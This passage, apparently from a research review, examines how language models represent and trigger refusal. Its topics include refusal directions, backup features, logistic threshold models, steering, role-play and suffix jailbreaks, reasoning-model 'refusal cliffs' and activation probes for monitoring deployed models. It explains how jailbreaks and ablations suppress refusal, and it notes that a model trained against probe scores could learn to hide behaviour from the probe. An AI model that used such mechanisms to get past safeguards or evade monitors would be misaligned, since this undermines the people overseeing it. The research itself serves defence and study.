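In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in refusal. They looked for features whose removal made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B answer harmful requests. They began with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those with little effect on the first word of the reply, which left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features had no effect in Llama and changed only five replies in Gemma.

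However, 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, it worked much less often. Llama answered 372 of 861 harmful requests instead of about 600, and Gemma answered 103 instead of about 280. Their explanation is that removing the active features switches on inactive ones, which then keep the refusal going.

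Such backups make the effect of a single ablation hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses when its score is above 2, and feature A contributes 4 to that score. Feature B is inactive while A is active but contributes 3 when A is ablated, so the model still refuses.

| Feature removed | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
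| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Feature A normally produces the refusal, but feature B can replace it. Anyone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the refusal disappears only when both are removed.

The evidence for backup features is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues removed the active features from Llama, 74% of the silent ones switched on at system tokens, nearly always at the marker that begins the text. That marker comes before the user's request and can't attend to it, so features there can't be responding to harm in the request. They may reflect a general disturbance from the ablation. In Gemma, the features switched on at a wider range of tokens. Raising their activity made Gemma describe meditation as harmful and, at higher strength, refuse to discuss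 it. The same intervention in Llama only made it insert the word "no" into its replies.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that compensation usually restores only part of the lost effect, varies widely between prompts and sometimes overshoots. An average can therefore hide prompts where an ablation had no effect and others where it had a large one. Apparent compensation can also come from sources other than a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work in which components that normally oppose an output became weaker after an ablation, which would also help the output recover. The paper treats ablation as one point on a scale of doses, so that researchers can see how an effect changes between a component's normal level and zero. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that searches limited to active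 features can also miss safety features that a jailbreak has suppressed.

### How much one dimension can explain

Supporters of the single-direction view can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that if many directions and features all make a model more or less likely to refuse, one number may still describe its behaviour well.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* supports this reply for safety refusals. It compares steering with one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One direction was enough to cause or prevent these refusals, and adding more helped little. Three methods of finding the direction gave similar control in Qwen, as did two of them in Llama. These results are compatible with refusal cones, because a model can have many directions that each control refusal on their own.

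The reply works less well for other refusals. When a system prompt told the models to refuse everything, removing the safety direction did little to stop them from refusing harmless requests. Five directions designed for these instructed refusals failed too. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's responses became incoherent. The method may explain part of this failure. The directions for instructed refusals came from the end of finished responses, which may contain little about the decision to refuse, while those for safety refusals came from the end of prompts.

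The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers train a model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model using stable rank, which measures how widely a set of vectors spreads over different directions. For the opening tokens of the refusals used in training, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / share of refusals with the most common opening token

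The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. Labunets found that more varied openings tended to spread the resulting changes in activations over more directions, and made removing a single direction less effective. A single direction may therefore work so well in many models partly because the refusals in their training examples are worded so similarly.

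### The shape of the boundary

Under the single-direction view, the refusal boundary should be flat. In a two-dimensional example with the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8), lowering an activation's first number by 4 and raising its second by 3 leaves the refusal score unchanged, so the boundary is a straight line. In the full residual stream, it would be a flat surface.

Even with many features, the boundary is still flat if each feature adds a fixed amount to the score for every unit of activity along its direction. The boundary bends when features interact. In the backup example, losing feature A lowers the score by 4 if feature B is unavailable but by only 1 if B can take over, so the effect of a change depends on the rest of the model's state.

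If refusal has separate triggers, the boundary between refusing and complying would consist of several surfaces that meet at edges. For example, a model might refuse if its harm score exceeds one threshold or if its score for missing information exceeds another. Lowering the harm score would then stop safety refusals but leave the others in place, much as Joad and colleagues observed in Gemma.

There is little direct evidence for a curved boundary. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) cites work in which Hildebrandt and colleagues found that refusal activations formed a complicated curved shape. They used UMAP, which compresses high-dimensional data into fewer dimensions and can distort distances. Even if the activations do form a curved shape, they could all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

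A more direct test would vary two directions at once and record where the model switches between answering and refusing. If the boundary is flat, a given increase along one direction would always offset the same decrease along the other. If the boundary is curved, the size of that decrease would change gradually from point to point, and if two surfaces meet at an edge, it would change suddenly there. Joad and colleagues varied the strength of only one direction at a time, so we can't tell from their curves which shape the boundary has.

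## Is there a threshold, and what does it mean to be below it?

The refusal boundary, whether flat or curved, separates internal states that usually lead to a refusal from those that usually lead to an answer. Researchers call this boundary a "threshold", but they also use the word for two other things.

- A feature's threshold is the input at which that one feature switches on. The sparse autoencoders that Joad and colleagues used learn a threshold for every feature. If it is 2, an input of 1.9 leaves the feature at zero and an input of 2.1 gives it an activation of 2.1.
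- The refusal boundary belongs to the whole model. At the boundary, the model is as likely to refuse as to answer.
- A cutoff is a number that researchers choose in order to sort prompts or results. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) counts a feature as steerable if amplifying it changes the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, because the rate had varied by only 3 or 4 points between phrasings of the prompts in pilot runs.

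A question about explosives in mining could switch on a feature for weapons, exceed a detector's cutoff and still get a helpful answer.

### The boundary as a probability

A logistic curve is a simple way to connect a prompt's score to the chance that the model refuses:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − θ)))

Here s is the refusal score, θ is the score at the boundary, and k sets how steep the curve is. When k is very large, the curve becomes the hard threshold of the single-direction account. If refusal depends on both a harm signal and a refusal signal, s can be a weighted sum of the two.

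Suppose that θ is 6 and k is 1.5. These numbers are invented, and so are the scores in the table.

| Request | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A plainly worded question about getting rid of bed bugs | 3 | 1% |
| A harmful request that a user has reworded | 5 | 18% |
| "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?" | 7 | 82% |
| A plainly worded harmful request | 9 | 99% |

The plain question about bed bugs and the reworded harmful request are both below the boundary, which means only that the model will probably answer them. Being below the boundary doesn't show that a request is safe or that the model has judged it safe. The question about annihilating bed bugs is harmless, but its alarming wording puts it above the boundary, so the model usually refuses it.

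Each extra point multiplies the odds of refusal by about 4.5, but the effect on the probability depends on the prompt's starting value. An increase from 3 to 4 raises the chance of refusal from 1% to 5%, while an increase from 5 to 6 raises it from 18% to 50%.

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. In ten runs, the reworded request would get about two refusals on average, with a 13% chance of getting none. The plain harmful request would get an answer about once in 91 runs. Some researchers remove this variation with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Each prompt then gets the same reply every time, so its measured refusal rate is either 0% or 100%.

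Labels add more uncertainty near the boundary. Joad and colleagues quote one model's reply to the XSTest question about annihilating bed bugs. The model said that, as an AI, it could not give specific pest control advice, and then offered general information. The labellers disagreed about whether the reply was a refusal.

### Why a score has no fixed meaning

A score of 5 has no meaning until we know the layer, the token and the model it comes from.

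The same prompt has a different score at each layer, so each layer needs its own θ. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, *Refusal Steering* compared projections at each layer with a measure of how confidently the model refused. The correlation was highest at layer 42, at 0.835, which accounts for about 70% of the variance. The steering vector came from the same dataset, though, so the relationship could be weaker for new prompts.

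The choice of token also varies between studies, and sometimes within one. Epifantsev and colleagues used the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, but the fifth from last for Llama 3.1 8B, so their cosine similarities for the two models are not directly comparable.

Models also differ in how much they respond to a change in score. Son and colleagues added refusal directions while models processed prompts they would normally accept. Refusals rose sharply in Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma. Gemma's smaller rise could mean that its curve is flatter or that its prompts started further below the threshold. Researchers would need to measure refusal at many strengths of the added direction to tell which.

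### Sharp or gradual

The logistic curve has some theoretical support. A model calculates each token's probability from numbers called logits, one for every possible token. If a model could only choose between one refusing token and one answering token, then:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(refusing logit − answering logit)))

If steering changes the difference between the logits at a constant rate, the probability of refusal follows a logistic curve exactly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a more general result for a simplified language model in which every concept has its own set of words. As steering towards a concept gets stronger, the total probability of its words rises along an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual words rises and then falls, because a few words end up with nearly all of the probability.

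They tested these predictions on eleven language models with 12 concepts, including joy, depression and evil, but not refusal. For each steering strength, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. The curves of concept presence against steering strength were mostly S-shaped. Some lost this shape when punctuation became the most probable next token and the replies became incoherent. They also proved that strong enough steering makes a real transformer's output independent of the prompt.

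Steering too strongly towards refusal can lower the refusal rate. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusals of unsafe requests rose with steering strength, peaked and then dropped to almost zero. The peak was 40% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B, depending on the dataset, and 90% to 95% in Qwen3-4B. The paper attributes the drop to damage to the model's internal representations. Garbled replies aren't necessarily harmful answers, so the drop doesn't mean the prompts have crossed back below the boundary.

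Joad and colleagues provide some of the most detailed measurements of refusal itself. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused harmless prompts at increasing strengths of two directions.

| Strength, relative to the weakest | Safety direction | Direction for incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 59% | 38% |
| 6 | 99% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 88% |

The safety direction produces a steep curve, while the direction for incomplete requests produces a more gradual one. The gap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts is widest at intermediate strengths, as a logistic model predicts. Harmful prompts cross the boundary first because they start with higher scores, and the gap closes when harmless prompts cross the boundary too.

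The start of these curves is harder to explain. Joad and colleagues built the test set so that unsteered Gemma refused exactly half of the harmless prompts and half of the harmful ones. At the weakest strength, refusals of harmful prompts rose to between 89% and 97%, but refusals of harmless prompts fell to between 20% and 29%. If steering only added the same amount to every score, it couldn't make any prompt less likely to be refused. Gemma may have refused some borderline harmless prompts when Joad and colleagues built the test set and answered them on a later run. But then refusals of harmless prompts should also have fallen when they steered Gemma weakly with sparse autoencoder features, and those refusals stayed between 44% and 52%. The fall may mean that steering changes more than one score.

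The refusal rate for a set of 100 prompts can rise gradually even if each prompt switches suddenly from answer to refusal, as long as the prompts switch at different strengths. Researchers could test whether individual prompts change suddenly or gradually by running each one many times at every strength and plotting its refusal rate separately.

The invented example also shows how a steady fall in score could cause the sudden collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw when they disabled safety neurons. Suppose a harmful prompt starts with a score of 9 and loses one point with each batch of disabled neurons. Its chance of refusal falls from 99% to 95%, 82%, 50%, 18% and then 5%. The first two batches seem to do little, and the next three remove most of the refusals.

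Epifantsev and colleagues found a link between a question's score and how often Llama 3.1 8B refused it. This is closer to a direct measurement because it involves no steering. The link fits a gradual curve better than a single hard threshold, but we can't tell how steep the curve is from averages over groups of questions.

### Setting every prompt to the same score

If the score alone determines refusal, the model should be equally likely to refuse a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same score. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) describes a way to test this.

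An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. The constant matters here because zero isn't necessarily a neutral score. In the two-number example, harmless prompts averaged 1.4 and harmful ones 6.4. Marshall and colleagues in effect measure from the harmless average and use the distance between the two averages as the unit:

position = (score − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average)

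The average harmless prompt is then at 0 and the average harmful one at 1. A prompt with a score of 2.0 is at 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, or 12% of the way from the harmless average to the harmful average.

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every prompt's score, so harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues instead replace each prompt's score with a chosen value. They do this at every token in one layer near the middle of the model, so no information can bypass the change. If refusal depended only on this score, the model would be equally likely to refuse harmful and harmless prompts set to the same value.

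In Llama 3 8B, the two curves were much closer than with ordinary steering but did not coincide, although they nearly met at positions slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. The score therefore accounts for much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but some other part of the activation also affects refusal. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their direction may be flawed, or that removing it may leave some information about refusal behind. A more thorough method of linear erasure did not help and often made the results worse. They leave open whether a nonlinear method would do better.

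In some of the ten models tested, no steering method could fully control refusal. The choice of zero point mattered most in RWKV, a recurrent model, which produced nonsense when its score was set to zero but coherent text when the score was set to the average for harmless prompts.

### A closed safety boundary

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, propose that harmful prompts the model recognises lie inside a closed region of activation space, and that a jailbreak works by moving a prompt out of this region in any of several directions. If so, a prompt could escape refusal by moving too far along the refusal direction, which is impossible with a single threshold.

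Gao and colleagues mapped 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna-7B, a chat model with little safety training. Earlier studies had typically used about 100 prompts, and some had found that jailbreaks looked like harmless requests. In this larger sample, harmless and harmful prompts overlapped, and most jailbreaks fell outside both groups.

The maps are weak evidence for a curved boundary, because two groups can overlap on a compressed map even if a flat surface separates them perfectly in the full space. A larger sample is still an improvement, because a flat surface can almost always separate a few hundred points in thousands of dimensions, even when their labels are random.

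Gao and colleagues tested this more directly by moving the activations of harmful prompts by increasing distances in random directions. Vicuna refused more than 99% of the prompts at first. Refusals then dropped sharply within one range of distances and more slowly outside it. Gao and colleagues treat the distance where refusals fell fastest as the approximate position of the safety boundary. This distance was greater in later layers, so they conclude that the safe region grows with depth.

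A simpler explanation for the drop is that the shifts may stop refusals by disrupting the model's processing in general. Vicuna-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction in a space of that size is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. A random shift of 10 units would therefore typically change the refusal score by only 10/√4096, or about 0.16. Activations also tend to grow in later layers, so disrupting them would take a larger shift there, whether or not a safe region exists.

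Gao and colleagues used their account to design a defence, Activation Boundary Defense. It pulls extreme values in the activations back towards their average:

new value = a × tanh(b × (value − average)) + average

With a = 2, b = 0.5 and an average of 0, a value of 0.2 barely changes, while 6 becomes 1.99. An automatic search chooses the layers and the values of a and b that stop the most jailbreaks while altering as few layers as possible. It mostly chose early and middle layers.

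The abstract reports an average success rate of over 98% against jailbreaks, but the table of successful defences shows that this figure fits Llama 2 much better than Vicuna.

| Jailbreak | Vicuna-7B, no defence | Vicuna-7B, defended | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
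| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The average over the four jailbreaks is 98% for Llama 2 and 69.5% for Vicuna. Gao and colleagues say that models with less safety training have unclear boundaries, which makes good settings harder to find. The defence had little effect on the quality of Vicuna's ordinary replies, which a judge model rated 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it.

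The results for Vicuna also count against the closed region as an explanation of refusal, because being inside the region is evidently not enough to make the model refuse. Gao and colleagues report that their defence moved all the jailbreak activations they measured into the region of harmful prompts, but more than half of the AutoDAN prompts still got past the defended model.

### Predicting what happens to new prompts

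A score is more useful if it works for prompts that researchers did not use to find the direction. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, rely on one to decide when to intervene in a model's replies. They compute a refusal direction from harmful prompts only, by subtracting the average activation for those the model answers from the average for those it refuses. Because both groups are harmful, the direction should contain less information about harm than the usual one. The score for a new prompt is its average similarity to this direction over all the layers:

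score = average over layers of cosine similarity(activation, refusal direction)

If the score is above zero, ALTSTEER steers the model first towards refusal and then towards an explanation or a safe alternative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of replies to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. But among replies that offered any alternative, the share that also leaked harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%.

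Kwon and colleagues chose zero because the score changes sign there, and then tested other cutoffs. The table shows how accurately each one separated harmful from harmless prompts.

| Cutoff | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 41.1% | 39.4% |
| −0.1 | 74.4% | 44.1% |
| 0 | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| 0.2 | 81.4% | 61.0% |

Zero was the best of the five cutoffs tested in both models, but the cutoffs are far apart, so a value such as 0.04 could be better. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that zero is optimal in general. The result also depends on which layers are used. When they used only the layer where they steer, a cutoff of zero flagged nearly every prompt in Qwen, and accuracy fell to 39.4%. The last layer alone was slightly more accurate than the average of all layers in both models, but it flagged more harmless prompts.

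ALTSTEER's detector flags prompts that score above zero, but the models' own refusal boundary seems to be lower. Without steering, Llama refused about 85% of the requests in the four harmful test sets, and Qwen refused about 90%. The detector flagged 76.5% of harmful prompts for Llama and 80.6% for Qwen. If both tests used the same requests, as the figures suggest, at least one in ten refused requests scored zero or below.

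A badly placed cutoff can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on harmless tasks. Kwon and colleagues compared ALTSTEER with CAST, an earlier method that steers a model towards refusal when a score at one layer passes a fitted cutoff. CAST's cutoff flagged many mathematics problems as harmful, and Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. In the same comparison, Latent Guard, the detector based on the harm signal, missed many harmful prompts. ALTSTEER's score separated harmful from harmless prompts better, but the harmless prompts were all mathematics problems, which should be easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

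A score can also rank prompts well without providing a good cutoff. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model and used activations from the first eight tokens of each reply to distinguish refusals from harmful answers. The detector scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen refusal 96% of the time. But the test set contained 226 refusals and only 14 harmful answers. The reported accuracy of 88.3% and F1 score of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 refusals. A useless detector that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 94.2%.

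### Refusal during reasoning

The score can change as a model writes its reply. Kwon and colleagues tracked similarity to the refusal direction during ALTSTEER's replies to harmful requests. It began at 0.08 to 0.10, fell below zero after about 25 tokens and settled near −0.05 as the replies moved from refusing to offering alternatives. A low score partway through a reply therefore doesn't mean the model is about to comply.

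This matters more for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from the activation at a single token. The classifier has the same logistic form as the curve in the invented example, with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers in place of k(s − θ). After training on 256 examples, it was more than 95% accurate on examples it had not seen.

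Yin and colleagues then applied the classifier to every token of the models' reasoning about harmful requests. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed text that marks the end of the reasoning. They call this drop a "refusal cliff". Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and the predicted chance of refusal sometimes rose at the end. When they cut the reasoning short in models with a cliff, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

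They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads in later layers that lower the refusal score at the final tokens. Disabling as few as 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. This is better evidence for suppression than a low score alone, because removing the suspected cause made the models refuse more.

Yin and colleagues' claim that the models intended to refuse before the cliff is less certain. The classifier's training examples were refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it could have learned to recognise harm rather than refusal. Its high scores during the reasoning might show only that the model still represents the request as harmful. This would fit the lasting harm signal and late refusal signal that Weng and colleagues found in Qwen reasoning models. The late rise in the refusal signal also matches what Yin and colleagues saw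 in their safer models.

Yin and colleagues used the size of the cliff to choose training data. They picked 700 of about 40,000 examples, all with large drops, and used them to fine-tune two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Harmful replies on one test set fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8B model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7B model. Training on the full set reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%. The main comparison doesn't include models trained on 700 random examples, so it is hard to know how much the choice of examples helped.

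The written reasoning also has its own effect on refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports experiments on 100 harmful instructions that reasoning models had refused. Steering away from refusal was less effective when the original reasoning stayed in place than when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. Reasoning from a steered run also affected refusal when the researchers inserted it into an unsteered run. Any definition of a reasoning model's refusal boundary therefore needs to include both the activation and the text so far. The natural place to measure the activation is the last token before the answer, because a score from earlier in the reasoning can be high even when the model goes on to comply.

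### Activation probes in deployed systems

Companies have started to use probes to monitor models that the public uses. A probe, like the one Yin and colleagues trained, is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes designed to detect when a user is misusing a model for cyberattacks.

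The right cutoff for these probes depends on how serious a mistake would be and how common misuse is, not on where the model starts to refuse. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 harmful ones and flag 999 harmless ones. A higher cutoff would reduce the false alarms but miss more misuse. An operator might accept that many false alarms if a flag only leads to a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

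The cyber probes learn from labels that a judge model assigns to sections of a conversation. The researchers exclude unlabeled sections from both training and evaluation. If those sections tend to be ambiguous, the probes will look more accurate in tests than they are in use. Each probe also applies one fixed policy to one model, and the researchers don't yet know how well their results transfer to other deployed systems.

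Their tests cover misuse by users, not attempts by a model to evade monitoring. They are interested in using probe scores as a training signal, but say that evasion is a particular concern if developers do this. A model trained to keep its score low could learn to behave better, or to represent the same behaviour in a way the probe doesn't detect.

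## What changes inside when a harmful request is not refused?

A harmful request can fall below the refusal boundary in two ways. It may fail to produce the activity that normally leads to a refusal, or it may produce that activity while other parts of the model reduce it. Only the second is suppression, although many papers use the word for any drop in that activity.

The difference is easiest to see in the input to a single safety feature:

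input = push from the request − push against it from other features

Suppose a plainly worded harmful request gives the feature an input of 10 − 2 = 8. One rewording weakens the push from the request, so the input becomes 4 − 2 = 2. Another leaves that push at 10 but activates features that work against it, so the input becomes 10 − 8 = 2. The feature's activation is the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure or change something else to distinguish the two.

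### Attention moves away from the request

Arditi and colleagues studied one jailbreak in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and ran each one alone, with the same adversarial suffix (text constructed to get past refusal), and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction was very high for the instructions alone and stayed high with the random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

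The eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions normally attended mainly to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and added much less to the refusal direction. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so more attention to the suffix means less for other text. If the harmful text is worth 5 units of refusal score and the rest of the prompt nothing, a head that gives the harmful text 80% of its attention adds 4 units, and one that gives it 20% adds 1.

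Arditi and colleagues say that the adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction, but their measurements fit at least as well with the direction receiving less input. The attention heads pass on less of the harmful text, and nothing in the analysis shows the suffix counteracting refusal directly. The researchers also did not test whether restoring attention to the harmful text would make the model refuse again. They acknowledge that one suffix in one model is not enough evidence for a full explanation.

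The paper contrasts its result with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if harm and refusal are separate signals and the suffix mainly affects the refusal signal.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports the same shift of attention across several models and kinds of jailbreak. It also finds that two existing defences, which alter the user's prompt, work better the more they restore attention to the unsafe part of the request. This evidence goes further than Arditi and colleagues', though altering a prompt can change much besides attention.

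In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) used four models' activations to measure how harmful requests seemed to them under 25 types of jailbreak. Perceived harm fell in most of the models, but they found no clear link between the size of the fall and how often a jailbreak worked. If jailbreaks work by making requests seem less harmful, larger falls should go with more success.

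A threshold could explain part of this, because the outcome would depend on where a prompt ends up rather than how far it fell. If the boundary is at 6, the model will probably still refuse a prompt that falls from 9 to 6.5 but answer one that falls only from 7 to 5.5. Some jailbreaks may also leave the harm signal unchanged, since the three families of rewording in *HARC* lowered the refusal signal, the harm signal or both.

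Ball and colleagues also computed a "jailbreak vector" from one type of jailbreak and used it to make other types less effective. This suggests that different jailbreaks share some of their internal effects. However, the evidence on perceived harm is only correlational.

### Harm signals that fade before the reply

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) followed the harm signal from the request to the start of the reply. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, then placed both inside four role-play framings. Refusal rates in four models, which initially ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, fell to 10.4% or less when averaged over the framings.

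To measure what happened inside, they took the difference of means between the harmful and harmless requests, once with the framing and once without. They then calculated how much of the original difference remained:

share retained = (framed difference · plain difference) / (plain difference · plain difference)

If the plain difference is (3, 4) and the framed difference is (1.5, 2), the share is 12.5 / 25 = 0.5. In the late layers of three models, for requests that the models stopped refusing once framed, the share was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request's tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the reply. For framed requests that the models still refused, the share just before the reply was 0.26 to 0.30.

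So even the refused requests had lost about 70% of the usual difference. This fits the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B that the refusal boundary lies much closer to the average harmless prompt than to the average harmful one. A model can apparently still refuse a request that has lost most of this difference, but not one that has lost nearly all of it.

The framed prompts also lacked a short system message that came with the plain ones, which could have affected the comparison. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern, and it is a useful check because its template has no system message in either case. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the fading but do not claim to have found its mechanism. The later tokens might receive less information about harm, or something might cancel that information when it arrives.

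The harm signal can also persist without safety-specific suppression. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply. A probe detected harm as strongly in prompts where the attack worked as in prompts the model refused. Restoring the harm direction during the first half of the reply brought the refusal rate to 42%, compared with 6% when it was restored during the second half. The paper attributes the attack's success to ordinary text continuation, in which an agreeable opening naturally leads to compliance.

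When a model does not refuse a harmful request, its tendencies to refuse and to continue the text may still compete. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies some attention heads that support refusal and others that continue the text, and proposes strengthening the refusal heads while counteracting the continuation heads.

Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B almost never refuses hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, and they tested whether a similar competition explains this. With open questions, the probability of a refusal opening rises gradually from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, it stays near zero, and the model settles on a letter between layers 15 and 18. When they ablated a few attention heads that promote the answer letters, the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads in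 the same layers had almost no effect.

Some of that rise may occur simply because probabilities sum to 1, so other openings become more likely when the letters become less likely. The heads also can't explain why the refusal score was low, because they lie in about layers 24 to 31 and the score was already low at layer 11. They seem to push the first word of the reply away from refusal after the refusal signal has failed to form. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the corresponding heads did not restore refusal.

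The refusal cliff that Yin and colleagues found in reasoning models is a clearer case of suppression, because disabling the attention heads that cause it makes the models refuse more often.

### Drive, suppression strength and safety criticality

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swadesh Swain and Sanghamitra Dutta of the University of Maryland looked for suppression in individual transcoder features. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt, and most methods ignore them. Swain and Dutta argue that some are inactive only because other features hold them down. They describe each safety feature with three measures:

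drive = vector the feature reads · average residual stream

suppression strength = sum over suppressors of |connection weight| × suppressor's average activation

safety criticality = refusals that become harmful answers without the feature / refusals tested

A suppressor is an active feature with a negative connection to the safety feature. The connection weight is the dot product of the vector the suppressor writes and the vector the safety feature reads. If the safety feature reads along (0.6, 0.8) and the suppressor writes (−1, 0), the weight is −0.6. At an activation of 5, the suppressor contributes 3 to the suppression strength.

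"Drive" is a slightly misleading name for the first measure, because it includes the effect of suppression as well as that of the request. A safety feature's suppressors in earlier layers write to the residual stream before the feature reads it. In the example with inputs of 8, 2 and 2, drive would therefore be 2 for both rewordings, even though only one of them involves suppression.

Swain and Dutta applied these measures to five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they selected 50 features that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then ablated the features one at a time. They counted a feature as relevant if ablating it turned even one refusal into a harmful answer, and between 78% and 100% of the features met this test. Ablating the most critical feature, which was in Gemma 3 4B, turned 82.5% of that model's refusals into harmful answers.

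In Gemma 2 2B, features for narrow topics tended to be more critical to refusal than broad ones. Removing a feature for requests to disclose confidential information changed 85% of the refusals tested, while removing one that covers nearly every kind of harm changed 49%. Swain and Dutta suggest that other features can compensate for the loss of the broad feature but not the narrow one.

Two of the five models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, are base models with no chat training. Gemma 2 2B "refuses" mostly by deflecting the request or echoing it, and pairs of judge models agreed on only 86% to 91% of its refusal labels. Another reason for caution is that in Qwen3-8B, about half of the 50 features are in the last layer, where they can influence only the choice of the next word.

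### Telling refused prompts from harmless ones

Swain and Dutta combine the three measures into a score called Counterfactual Activation Potential (CAP). They first express drive and suppression strength relative to the average for the model's safety features, then multiply:

CAP = relative drive × relative suppression × safety criticality

A high CAP score is not reliable evidence that a feature is both strongly driven and strongly suppressed. The score multiplies drive, suppression and criticality, so two negative values can produce a high score, contrary to the paper's claim that it is high only when all three are high. One feature in Gemma 3 4B has below-average drive (−0.72) and suppression (−0.68), but with a criticality of 0.72 it gets a CAP of 0.35. That was the highest score among the ten Gemma features compared before and after rewording.

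They also trained a probe on the three measures to distinguish refused harmful prompts from harmless ones. The table gives the probability that each method scores a random refused prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference-of-means direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| Probe on the activations of all active features | 0.668 | 0.421 |
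| Probe on the three measures for 50 features | 0.788 | 0.719 |

Swain and Dutta conclude that a single refusal direction characterises individual prompts poorly. But they compared the projection, a single number with nothing to fit, with a probe that learned weights for 150 inputs. Their prompts are also difficult, since many of the harmless ones resemble jailbreaks. Single projections have done much better on easier sets, such as harmful requests mixed with mathematics problems.

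A fairer comparison uses the ordinary activations of the same 50 features, which gave 0.657 in Gemma 2 2B. The measures therefore contain information that the activations lack. Much of it probably comes from drive, which had the largest weights in the probe and has a value even when a feature is inactive. Drive is a projection of the residual stream, so a probe trained directly on the residual stream would be the natural test of whether the suppression measure adds anything. Safety criticality can't help the probe because it is the same for every prompt.

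### The same request before and after rewording

To see what a jailbreak does to these features, Swain and Dutta took harmful requests that a model refused and had another language model change the framing, but not the request itself, until the first model complied. They then compared ten features in each of three chat models.

| Model | Activation fell and suppression rose | Activation fell without more suppression | Activation rose |
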